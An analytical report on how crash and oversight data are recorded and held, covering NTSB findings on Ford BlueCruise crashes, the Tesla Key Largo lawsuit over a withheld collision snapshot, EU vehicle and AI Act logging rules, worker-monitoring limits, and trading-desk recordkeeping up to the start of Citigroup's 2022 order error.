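Ford collects telematics on alerts from a limited number of randomly selected cars, and both of these cars happened to be among them. Otherwise, investigators would have had the last five seconds of gaze data but nothing about the earlier alerts. Some information was unavailable by design. For example, the BlueCruise module records that the car requested a collision warning, but not whether the warning reached the driver.

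Investigators' dependence on Ford for the data was as much of a problem as the gaps in it. Police could read the airbag modules themselves, but the NTSB needed Ford's help to read the driver monitoring data, and Ford needed a special tool from the monitoring system's supplier. According to the NTSB, neither it nor the police could even have established that BlueCruise was on without this help. Ford provided it, but an investigation shouldn't depend on the goodwill of a company whose product is under suspicion. The same problem arose after a fatal Tesla crash in Key Largo, Florida.

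Ford learned of the first crash two weeks after it happened, when the driver posted on an internet forum that Ford staff monitor. It learned of the second after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company. Ford's telematics were not designed to report crashes and did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed.

### What US rules require

Federal regulation does not require cars to have an event data recorder, but it specifies what a recorder must store if a car has one. NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of cars from the 2021 model year can record such data. The required data include the car's speed before the crash, but not whether partial automation was on, what alerts it gave or where the driver was looking. In December 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from two readings a second to ten, but added no data on automation.

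The NTSB had been asking for such data since 2017, after its investigation of the Williston crash. In its autumn 2024 agenda, NHTSA planned to start work on a rule to add data on partial automation to the required list. It dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB called the government's inaction "alarming".

Since 2021 a separate NHTSA order has required manufacturers to report serious crashes if partial automation was in use within the previous 30 seconds, but it does not require them to collect the data that would reveal those crashes. Ford reported 35 incidents up to December 2025 and listed telematics as the source for only two. Tesla, which learns of most of its crashes through telematics, reported 2,439, about 85% of the total. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. The order also gives companies a reason to collect less data, because they would then have fewer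 crashes to report and might look safer than their competitors.

### Stricter tests of driver monitoring

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings, already tests for the weaknesses that these crashes exposed. According to the NTSB, driver monitoring in cars that seek Euro NCAP's top ratings must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds, compared with Ford's five. It must also detect repeated short glances away from the road that add up to ten seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets that count. Finally, it must detect phone use, including when the phone is held near the upper left or upper right of the steering wheel.

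None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would have reset the Euro NCAP count, but the rule may not have saved anyone. On the most cautious reading of the data, his time looking away reached ten seconds only at about the moment of impact. The three-second limit would have triggered a warning two seconds sooner during each of his earlier long looks, but he had already gone back to the console after one alert and might have done so again.

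The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, has tested the safeguards in partial automation since 2024. It checks how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it notices a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can fool it into detecting a hand. The IIHS rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems. That rating should be taken seriously, since a camera reveals more than a torque sensor, but it also suggests that some competitors may have worse problems.

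### The NTSB's recommendations and Ford's response

In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. The NTSB said these systems should warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight, and time alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars. It also recommended that cars automatically notify their manufacturer after any crash the manufacturer must report to NHTSA.

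The NTSB asked NHTSA to require vehicles to record, at a minimum, whether the automation was available, whether it was engaged or had blocked an attempt to engage it, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults in it or in related systems such as driver monitoring, but the NTSB did not list gaze data.

This omission is serious because an alert record preserves the system's judgement but not the observations behind it. If NHTSA added the listed items to its current rule, which has a 20-second recording period, the San Antonio record would contain one alert, 8 seconds before impact, and none after it. An investigator could easily conclude that the driver had heeded the warning. The Philadelphia record would contain no alerts, because the only one came 26 seconds before impact. The data would make both drivers look more attentive than they were and would hide the faults in Ford's monitoring.

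Gaze data needs careful handling, and European law restricts how long systems may keep it. Ford's module seems a reasonable compromise, because it saves the driver's gaze only after a trigger such as an airbag deployment or hard braking and so keeps no permanent record of ordinary trips. If it had saved 30 seconds instead of five, the NTSB would not have had to estimate how long the San Antonio driver had looked away. The recommended list is only a minimum, so NHTSA could still add gaze to it.

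Ford has not committed to any of the changes. In a statement quoted in CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, it promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration". It added that the NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, and called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents". The statement is misleading about the San Antonio crash, where the driver of the stationary Honda was drunk but police found no signs that the Ford driver was intoxicated. The NTSB also criticised the design of Ford's driver monitoring, which worked as intended but failed to detect a distracted driver.

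Ford has updated BlueCruise since the crashes, but David Shepardson of Reuters reported that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy thought the newer version would not have prevented them. He also reported that NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise under way. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers have covered a billion miles in the system's hands-free mode.

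Ford is now building the next generation of the system in-house. Its chief executive has called the current one "largely a supplier-based system" (Levin, *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*), and Ford expects the change to let it collect more data. The change may also let Ford read its cars' records after a crash without a supplier's tool. Police and the NTSB would still need Ford's help to read them, unless NHTSA requires manufacturers to store the data in a form that outsiders can read.

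## Tesla's Key Largo crash: the manufacturer holds the evidence

Ford helped investigators read its cars' records after the BlueCruise crashes. Tesla was much less helpful in a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida. For well over a year, it told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the most detailed record of the crash, though the record had been on its servers since that night.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road, using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car continued to steer. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car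 ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

McGee called 911 and said "I dropped my phone" and "I was looking down". He later acknowledged that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. His own statements were enough to establish, without a gaze log, that he had stopped supervising the car. Finding out what the car had detected was much harder because Tesla controlled most of that evidence.

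### Where the data went

After a serious crash, a Tesla packages video and sensor data into a "collision snapshot" and sends it to the company. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, traced the snapshot from McGee's car. The car uploaded it automatically, Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice. The deleted files stayed on a chip in the car, but only a specialist could recover them.

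Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol asked a Tesla lawyer in May 2019 whether he needed a subpoena to get the crash data. Riso testified that the lawyer said no and told him what to write in a letter instead. Tesla gave him call logs and the owner's manual but no data from the Autopilot computer, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, a fiercely critical article that quotes the trial transcripts.

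In June, Riso took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre. One ran the car's central screen, and the other, the Autopilot control unit, held the deleted snapshot. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told Riso the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit, but Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence that contradicted it.

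The victims' lawyers began asking for the data in May 2023. Tesla gave them video from the forward-facing camera and some logs, but said the car had never sent a snapshot. According to the court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla explained that it normally indexes a snapshot by the Autopilot unit's identifier and the files inside it by the trip's identifier. Tesla said it had searched for both identifiers, found neither, and concluded that nothing had arrived.

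In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, warned that this could destroy evidence, because the unit might install updates over the deleted files. The two sides agreed that he could work from an exact copy of the unit's stored data. He opened the copy that October and within minutes found the deleted data, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data all along.

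The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence and asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against the company without a trial. She refused. After reviewing the depositions, she found a "negligent failure" to locate the data but not enough evidence that Tesla had withheld it on purpose. She ordered the company to pay the costs of recovering it. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, later told the jury, "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did," and told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy".

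That explanation fits poorly with the testimony of a manager on the Autopilot team, who said that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Tesla replied that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data survived. If someone did try to delete the data, its survival shows that the attempt failed but doesn't explain why anyone made it.

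### What the data showed about McGee

Tesla also had a record of how McGee had supervised the car on earlier trips. Autopilot checked whether his hands were on the wheel, not where he was looking. If he ignored too many warnings, he received a "strikeout", which locked him out of the system. According to the summary-judgment order, he received 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often got around a lockout by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have led to another strikeout.

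Tesla presented McGee as a reckless driver who ignored its warnings. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had recorded his misuse and let it continue. Both were right, but the plaintiffs' argument is more relevant to whether the system was safe, since 23 strikeouts were strong evidence that the lockouts did not work on him. Their expert Mary Cummings testified that changes Tesla made in a later recall would probably have suspended him from Autopilot that day. She also conceded that he might have been distracted by his phone in a car without Autopilot.

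In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) emphasised that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, and argued that this indicated to the system that he was in control. But by Tesla's own account he was holding the wheel with one hand and feeling for his phone with the other, so the reading also supported the plaintiffs' criticism of Autopilot's driver monitoring. Electrek reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer disputed the reading itself, telling the jury that the snapshot showed McGee's hands off the wheel.

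The alerts also show how much depends on the way a party summarises a log, because Tesla's summary gives a different impression from the court's timings. Tesla said McGee received one audible and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before impact, which suggests he was ignoring urgent alarms as he approached the junction. According to the court's order, the car displayed a message 66 seconds before impact that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. The only later alert the order mentions is a visual one 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot switched itself off. If both accounts are accurate, the other three warnings came in the nine seconds before the cruise-control message, and McGee then drove for more than a minute without any warning.

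### What it showed about the car

The plaintiffs' experts used the snapshot to make a video of what the car had detected. The car identified the parked Tahoe from about 170 feet and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 mph, it would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs also said the car's radar had picked up the Tahoe from over 350 feet, nearly four seconds away. Yet the car planned a path straight through the Tahoe and neither braked nor sounded a warning.

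The plaintiffs said the video proved that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver. Smith told the jury that the same video was "amazingly helpful" to Tesla because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The car's detection distances give little support to Smith's argument, which depends on how far away McGee could have seen the junction.

Tesla's stronger argument was that the detections came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for developing future features and could not brake or steer. It also argued that emergency braking systems in 2019 responded only to vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that braking for objects beside the road would have caused dangerous false alarms. If so, the video does not prove that the emergency braking malfunctioned. That would not settle whether Tesla should have let drivers use Autopilot on that road. The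 owner's manual said the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car did not enforce this.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Tesla owed more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, or about $243 million in total, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

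It is unclear how much the missing data contributed to the award. Tesla argued that accusations of a cover-up had inflamed the jury, and quoted Cummings, who was not on the jury, telling the press that the cover-up helped to explain the punitive damages. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman and the lawyer Mike Nelson, neither of whom worked on the case, pointed instead to Tesla's marketing, weak driver monitoring and failure to restrict where drivers could use Autopilot.

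Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla has appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Tesla argues, among other things, that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation a defendant owes. If the court agreed, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million.

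The crash data has led to few visible safety improvements. Tesla recalled cars to strengthen Autopilot's driver monitoring, but it did so in response to a broader NHTSA investigation. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, citing 20 crashes since the recall.

### The problem of custody

A company that holds the records of both the machine and its overseer can release only those that count against the overseer. If Electrek's account is right, Riso received evidence of McGee's phone use and of the instructions McGee had ignored, but nothing about what Autopilot had detected. Given Bloom's finding, this should not be treated as a proven scheme. But a careless search for records can harm a driver as much as a dishonest one, and a company has little incentive to search thoroughly for evidence that might be used against it.

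McGee admitted his mistake immediately. A driver who blamed the car would have been in a much weaker position, especially without lawyers who could hire a hacker. The public learned of the missing snapshot largely because the plaintiffs turned down a confidential settlement. Tesla had settled at least four other cases before trial, and Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports another settlement this September. Settlements compensate families sooner but can keep the data from the public.

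American courts already require companies to keep evidence once they should expect a lawsuit, and sometimes punish violations severely. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a dispute between two self-driving car companies in which one left an auto-delete setting on and destroyed months of company email. The judge entered a default against that company. But the rules "do not demand perfection", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting-in-Part Motion for Sanctions for Spoliation* (2016).

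Preserving the data alone would not have solved the problem in Key Largo, where the snapshot survived but Tesla failed to produce it. The plaintiffs weakened their own case for sanctions by recovering the data, because Bloom reasoned that they now had everything they needed for trial. A more useful rule would require the manufacturer to send the car's owner and the police a receipt listing the files it has received. McGee's car already stored such a confirmation, but nobody outside Tesla could read it without taking the computer apart.

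Koopman advises people involved in a serious Tesla crash to make sure nobody touches the car's computer, and to document who handles the memory card inside it. Nelson suggests asking the insurer to hold the wreck, because he has seen insurers sell damaged cars for parts before anyone could examine them. Police or a neutral laboratory could preserve this evidence more reliably than a grieving family.

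Having the data, however, is not enough if investigators don't know it exists or can't read it. The Highway Patrol held the snapshot for five years without knowing it, and Ford controlled the tools for reading its cars' gaze data. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened its controls so much that he couldn't repeat the recovery today. Those controls may also protect owners from thieves and snoops, which is a reasonable objection to giving everyone access. Koopman says the card can hold data going back to the day the owner bought the car, so an independent custodian should extract only the period around the crash.

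A company that relies on data about a driver could be required to release the machine's data for the same period to the driver, the victims and investigators. Manufacturers could reasonably ask a court to keep trade secrets out of public view. Drivers would need protection too, perhaps through legal limits on how others may use the recordings, like those for cockpit recorders. Enforcing the requirement would also be difficult. Electrek reports that in October 2025 a Florida state judge found that Tesla had shown "deliberate disregard" for two court orders to share evidence in a different wrongful-death case.

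The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, raises the most serious objection, that punishing a company for how a reckless driver misuses a safety feature will discourage companies from developing such features. The same worry applies to records. Tesla's log of strikeouts helped the plaintiffs, so another manufacturer might decide not to keep one. Regulators could prevent this by requiring every manufacturer to record a minimum set of data on both the driver and the car.

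Manufacturers would also benefit from independent access. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That finding is far more credible from the NTSB than it would have been from Tesla.

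## European law: gaze data deleted, reviewers' actions logged

Every new car sold in the European Union must monitor where its driver is looking and then delete the data. For other kinds of AI, the EU's AI Act will instead require companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. In one case, those logs must identify the people who checked the results.

### The closed-loop rule

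*Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires new vehicles to have, among other safety equipment, a system that warns distracted drivers. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, the requirement for this system has applied to new models since 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles since 7 July 2026.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) give the technical details. At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds, for example at their lap or the gear lever. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. The system may use a camera but must not identify the driver. Drivers can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

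Article 6(3) of the 2019 regulation requires the system to work as a "closed loop", keeping only the data it needs to do its job. It must never make the data available to third parties, and the data must be "immediately deleted after processing".

There are good privacy reasons for deleting gaze data. Nobody can buy a new car without the system. Insurers, employers and the police would be interested in stored gaze data, and drivers who feared that might switch the warning off and lose its protection.

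Immediate deletion, however, deprives investigators of important evidence. In the San Antonio crash, it would have destroyed the gaze log, which was evidence against both the driver and Ford's software.

The European warning could also miss repeated short looks away from the road. None of the San Antonio driver's last glances at the console reached 3.5 seconds. The rules don't require a warning for long looks at the windscreen or within ten degrees of it, so a phone held in front of the windscreen might not trigger one. If these gaps contribute to crashes, the deletion rule will make the gaps harder to find.

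The rule is less clear for partial automation. Article 6(3) covers distraction and drowsiness warnings but doesn't mention the separate driver monitoring that partial automation uses. The Commission lets the distraction warning switch off while a partial automation system is active and doing its own driver monitoring. A manufacturer could therefore argue that it may keep gaze data from that monitoring, although general data protection law would still apply.

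The same regulation requires an event data recorder, which US rules leave optional. The recorder must save the car's speed, braking and the state of its safety systems around a crash. It must not store anything that identifies the car or its owner, and authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis. European investigators can therefore expect a good record of the car's movements but little evidence of what the driver was doing.

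### What self-driving cars must record

A record can be useful without pictures of the driver. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree on common vehicle rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane keeping, which drives the car on motorways. Unlike with partial automation, the driver doesn't have to watch the road but must be available to take over when the car signals.

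Cars with this feature must have a data storage system for automated driving. The amended UNECE regulation requires the system to record the following events.

| Event | Details recorded |
|---|---|
| Automation switched on | Date and time |
| Automation switched off | Whether the driver used the off control, steered, accelerated or braked |
| Car asks the driver to take over | Whether the cause was a planned or unplanned event, an unavailable driver, an empty seat or unfastened belt, a system failure, or the driver's use of the brake, accelerator or indicator |
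| Car weakens or blocks a driver's input | Date and time |
| Emergency manoeuvre | Start and end |
| Car begins a manoeuvre to minimise risk, such as stopping | Date and time |
| Lane change or deliberate lane crossing | Start and end, and whether the car abandoned a lane change |
| Crash | Detected collision, or a trigger for the event data recorder |
| Severe failure | Whether it affected the automation or the vehicle |

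Every entry carries a date and a time accurate to within a second. The car has to keep some of the lane-change entries only if an emergency or collision soon follows. Investigators must also be able to tell which software version was running.

The regulation avoids several of the problems investigators had with Ford and Tesla. Investigators must be able to read the data through a standard port, even after a crash that cuts the car's power, and the manufacturer must provide instructions. The storage must resist tampering, and the automation can't switch on unless the recorder is working.

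But the log keeps only the software's assessment of the driver. The car treats a driver as available if at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have indicated it within the last 30 seconds. If the software wrongly classed a dozing driver as available, the log wouldn't show the mistake. The car must also warn an unavailable driver for up to 15 seconds before it asks them to take over, but that first warning isn't on the list of logged events, so a driver could need it ten times in an hour without the log showing it.

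The log is much better at establishing who was responsible for driving. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, explain that if the log confirms the automation was in control, liability in Great Britain would fall on the company authorised to run the system, not on the person in the car. They add that ordinary event data recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they can miss collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

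Governments adopted UN rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that these vehicles must store safety data and make it available for oversight. An amendment to the draft would have required images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation.

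### The gap in partial automation

Partial automation depends most on a watchful driver, yet its rules require less evidence of what the driver did. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. It must warn a driver who looks away for five seconds, and strengthen the warning if they don't look back within another three. If the driver ignores further warnings, the car must stop safely.

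A 200-millisecond glance at the road can be enough for a driver to count as paying attention again, the same length that reset the timer in Ford's cars. Manufacturers must address repeated short looks away, for example by requiring a longer look at the road, but the regulation lets them choose the method.

Unlike Regulation 157, Regulation 171 has no section requiring an on-board recorder. Instead, manufacturers must notify the authorities of any serious crash they learn of in which the system was on during the previous five seconds. They must also report yearly totals, including how often cars stopped themselves because the driver didn't respond. These totals may reveal a bad design, but they won't help an investigator find out what a driver did before a particular crash. Like the American reporting order, the notification rule misses crashes that the manufacturer never learns of.

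In 2026, a UN working party approved a draft that would extend hands-free driving and strengthen driver monitoring, and sent it to a vote in June. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the changes brought partial automation too close to full automation. If they did, drivers would have even more reason to stop watching the road, and a record of the warnings they received would become more valuable.

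Governments and manufacturers are already discussing such a record. At a UN meeting in April 2026, Germany supported having event data recorders log distraction and drowsiness warnings and partial automation, because these systems already feature in real accidents. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*, a body representing American carmakers objected that the recorder was not meant as a research tool. Britain wanted more time, and the United States wanted the working group to reach agreement first.

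Industry groups proposed that recorders cover the previous 240 seconds for distraction warnings and the previous 600 seconds for drowsiness warnings (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This would affect privacy little, because the recorder would save only the time since a warning, not gaze data. In the Philadelphia crash, it would have recorded the only alert. In San Antonio, a single figure for the time since the last warning would have recorded the second alert but not the first. Neither record would have shown where the driver looked after the alerts.

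Any change will take years to take effect. The Commission wanted the new requirements to apply from 2029, industry wanted 2031, and France asked for an extension until September 2034 for all new vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's duties on logging and oversight apply directly to high-risk systems other than cars, such as AI that companies use to screen job applicants or assess people for credit. The Commission must still take these duties into account when it writes future rules for automated vehicles. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk categories.

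Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify risks and allow the provider (usually the developer) and the deployer (the organisation using the system) to monitor how it works. Articles 19 and 26 require each of them to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That is a short time to keep evidence, given that the victims' lawyers in the Key Largo case began asking Tesla for data four years after the crash.

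Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties help an investigator because they concern the employer's decisions as well as the overseer's. A company that gave its reviewers no training or authority would have trouble blaming them alone.

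The strictest logging rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on security footage against a database. Article 14(5) forbids the deployer from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 12(3) requires the log to record who those people were, when the system was used, which database it searched and which input produced the match.

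This rule might have made the police in Detroit more careful before they arrested a man on a plainly wrong match. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration or border control, where a false match can do the most harm. The rule also doesn't require the log to contain what each person saw, how long they looked or whether one of them had doubts.

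For other high-risk systems, the Act doesn't expressly require a log of who reviewed an output or whether they overrode it. It never requires a record of dwell time, attention or what was on the overseer's screen. A regulator might read the general logging duty in Article 12 to include overrides, since overrides can reveal risks. Without that reading, a bank could keep a complete log of its credit-scoring system's outputs and still have no evidence that anyone had read them.

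Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Limits on monitoring workers

An employer that records more than the AI Act requires must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The employer must have a specific, legitimate purpose, collect only the data that purpose requires and delete the data when they are no longer needed. Workers' consent is rarely a valid legal basis, because they depend on the employer for their income and can't easily refuse.

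An approval log is fairly easy to justify under this test, because it records a decision the employee made as part of the job and the organisation often needs to know who made it. Continuous video of the employee's face is much harder to justify, especially if a seeded test could measure their performance less intrusively.

The French data protection authority, CNIL, made a similar distinction in December 2024, when it fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring. The company's software took screenshots and counted periods without keyboard or mouse activity as inactivity. CNIL objected that employees might have spent those periods in meetings or on the phone.

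Employers may also need the workforce's agreement. In Germany, the works council, which employees elect, has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A works council could insist, for example, that managers use override data to investigate incidents and not to rank individuals.

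The AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, which may include software that monitors overseers. A company that used AI to score its reviewers' attention would then have to tell the workers and their representatives before using it, and appoint someone to oversee the scoring.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its introductory text excludes physical states such as fatigue from the definition of emotion and gives detecting tired pilots and drivers as an example, so the ban does not cover a drowsiness alarm for a lorry driver.

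Commission guidelines from 2025 allow eye tracking that checks where students look during an online exam, but treat emotion recognition that infers students' interest and attention as prohibited. By analogy, an employer could probably track whether a reviewer was looking at the screen, but software that judged from the reviewer's expression whether they were bored or engaged would be at serious risk of breaking the ban. The safety exception might permit some of these systems, but the Commission interprets it narrowly.

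### Misuse of recordings

People have good reason to fear stored recordings. In April 2023, Reuters reported that groups of Tesla employees had shared private clips from customers' car cameras on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. One clip showed a naked man walking up to a car. Tesla told customers that the recordings were anonymous, but seven former employees said their software could show where a recording was made, which might reveal where the owner lived. The best-known clips showed scenes around cars, but years of footage from inside a car could be just as revealing.

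Illinois takes a different approach from the EU. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 allows companies to collect scans of a person's face geometry if they give written notice and obtain written consent. People can sue violators for $1,000 if the violation was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. Truck drivers have sued suppliers of driver-facing cameras under the law. In *Karling v. Samsara*, a driver alleged that the supplier had collected his facial data without the required consent, and in 2022 a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the case.

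This gives drivers a remedy that doesn't depend on a regulator, but a form is weak protection for someone who may lose their job for refusing to sign it. The EU's closed-loop rule protects drivers whether or not they sign anything, but it also stops them from keeping evidence that would clear them. The car must delete its data even if the camera recorded the driver watching the road before a crash.

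### Ways to limit a recording

Lawmakers have several options between deleting everything and keeping everything, and they can combine them.

| Limit | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Record events but no images | Who was in control, and any warnings, approvals and overrides | Evidence that the software misjudged the overseer |
| Keep data only around a trigger | Detailed evidence about a serious failure | Earlier behaviour, near misses and failures that don't set off the trigger |
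| Store data only on the device | Full detail, out of reach of the manufacturer's staff | Patterns across many devices, and everything if the device is destroyed |
| Require a legal order for access | Full detail for cases that reach a court | Speed, and access for people who can't afford a lawyer |

Recording only events works best where the overseer's decisions already pass through a computer, as in an approval queue. It works worst for drivers, because their main failure is often to do nothing, which leaves no event to record.

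Local storage would have prevented Tesla's employees from browsing clips, but locally stored data also needs protection from automatic deletion like that used in McGee's car.

A legal order protects people from casual snooping by outsiders, but not by staff of the company that holds the data. It also helps only if the company can find the data and admits to having it. A new EU directive on product liability gives companies a stronger reason to search properly. For products put on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply. This presumption, which the manufacturer can try to rebut, is a much heavier penalty than the recovery costs Tesla had to pay in the Key Largo case.

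For cars with partial automation, the most sensible combination would be a permanent local log of warnings and handovers, plus about 30 seconds of gaze directions that the car saves only after a crash. At Ford's rate of five readings a second, the car would save 150 gaze readings and no pictures of anyone's face. The driver and independent investigators should both have access to the data. The EU would probably have to amend or clarify Article 6(3) first, at least for cars that use one system for both distraction warnings and partial automation.

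## Trading desks: recorded communications and Citigroup's overridden warnings

European law requires banks to keep their traders' calls and messages for at least five years, whereas it requires cars to delete what they observe about their drivers. Trading desks also rely heavily on automation. A trader typically decides what to sell and how much, and an algorithm splits the order and times each sale. If the trader makes a mistake, the algorithm can carry it out in 13 countries within seconds.

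### What a trading desk must record

The main EU law is MiFID II, a directive on financial markets that has applied since 2018. Article 16(7) requires firms to record calls and electronic messages about client orders and about trades on the firm's own account, even if no trade results. Firms must keep the recordings for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. They must also take reasonable steps to stop staff from doing this business on private devices that the firm can't record. Britain kept similar rules after it left the EU.

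Technical standards require firms to report, for each trade, the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the person or algorithm that carried it out. If several contributed, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. An investigator can use the report to decide whom to question first, but it records a shared decision under a single name or code.

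American rules are similar but split among several regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep business messages for at least three years, along with a record of each order. Its general rules don't require them to record phone calls, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps, requires many firms to record calls that lead to trades. A database called the Consolidated Audit Trail tracks orders for American shares and options from origin to execution or cancellation.

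These rules all focus on what traders said and did. They don't require a firm to keep a copy of what was on a trader's screen, which turned out to be crucial at Citigroup.

No compliance department could read and listen to everything it stores, so firms use two kinds of surveillance software. Trade surveillance looks for suspicious patterns in orders, such as spoofing, in which a trader places large orders to move the price and cancels them before anyone can accept them. Communications surveillance searches messages and transcribed calls for telling phrases, such as a request to continue on a mobile phone, and newer systems try to classify messages by meaning. When the software raises an alert, a compliance officer can compare the trade with what the trader was saying at the time.

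The software finds only what a firm has set it up to detect. Since 2016, the EU's Market Abuse Regulation has required firms to monitor orders as well as completed trades. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in financial markets, fined Citigroup's London trading company £12.6 million in August 2022 for implementing this requirement badly. The FCA found that the company had taken 18 months to identify and assess the kinds of abuse it needed to detect. By the time of the fine, the company had also made a much more public mistake, unrelated to market abuse.

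### How $58 million became $444 billion

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge, to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct what happened. The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks.

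A spreadsheet tool for building the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the sale directly into the order management system. The screen had one field for the dollar value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

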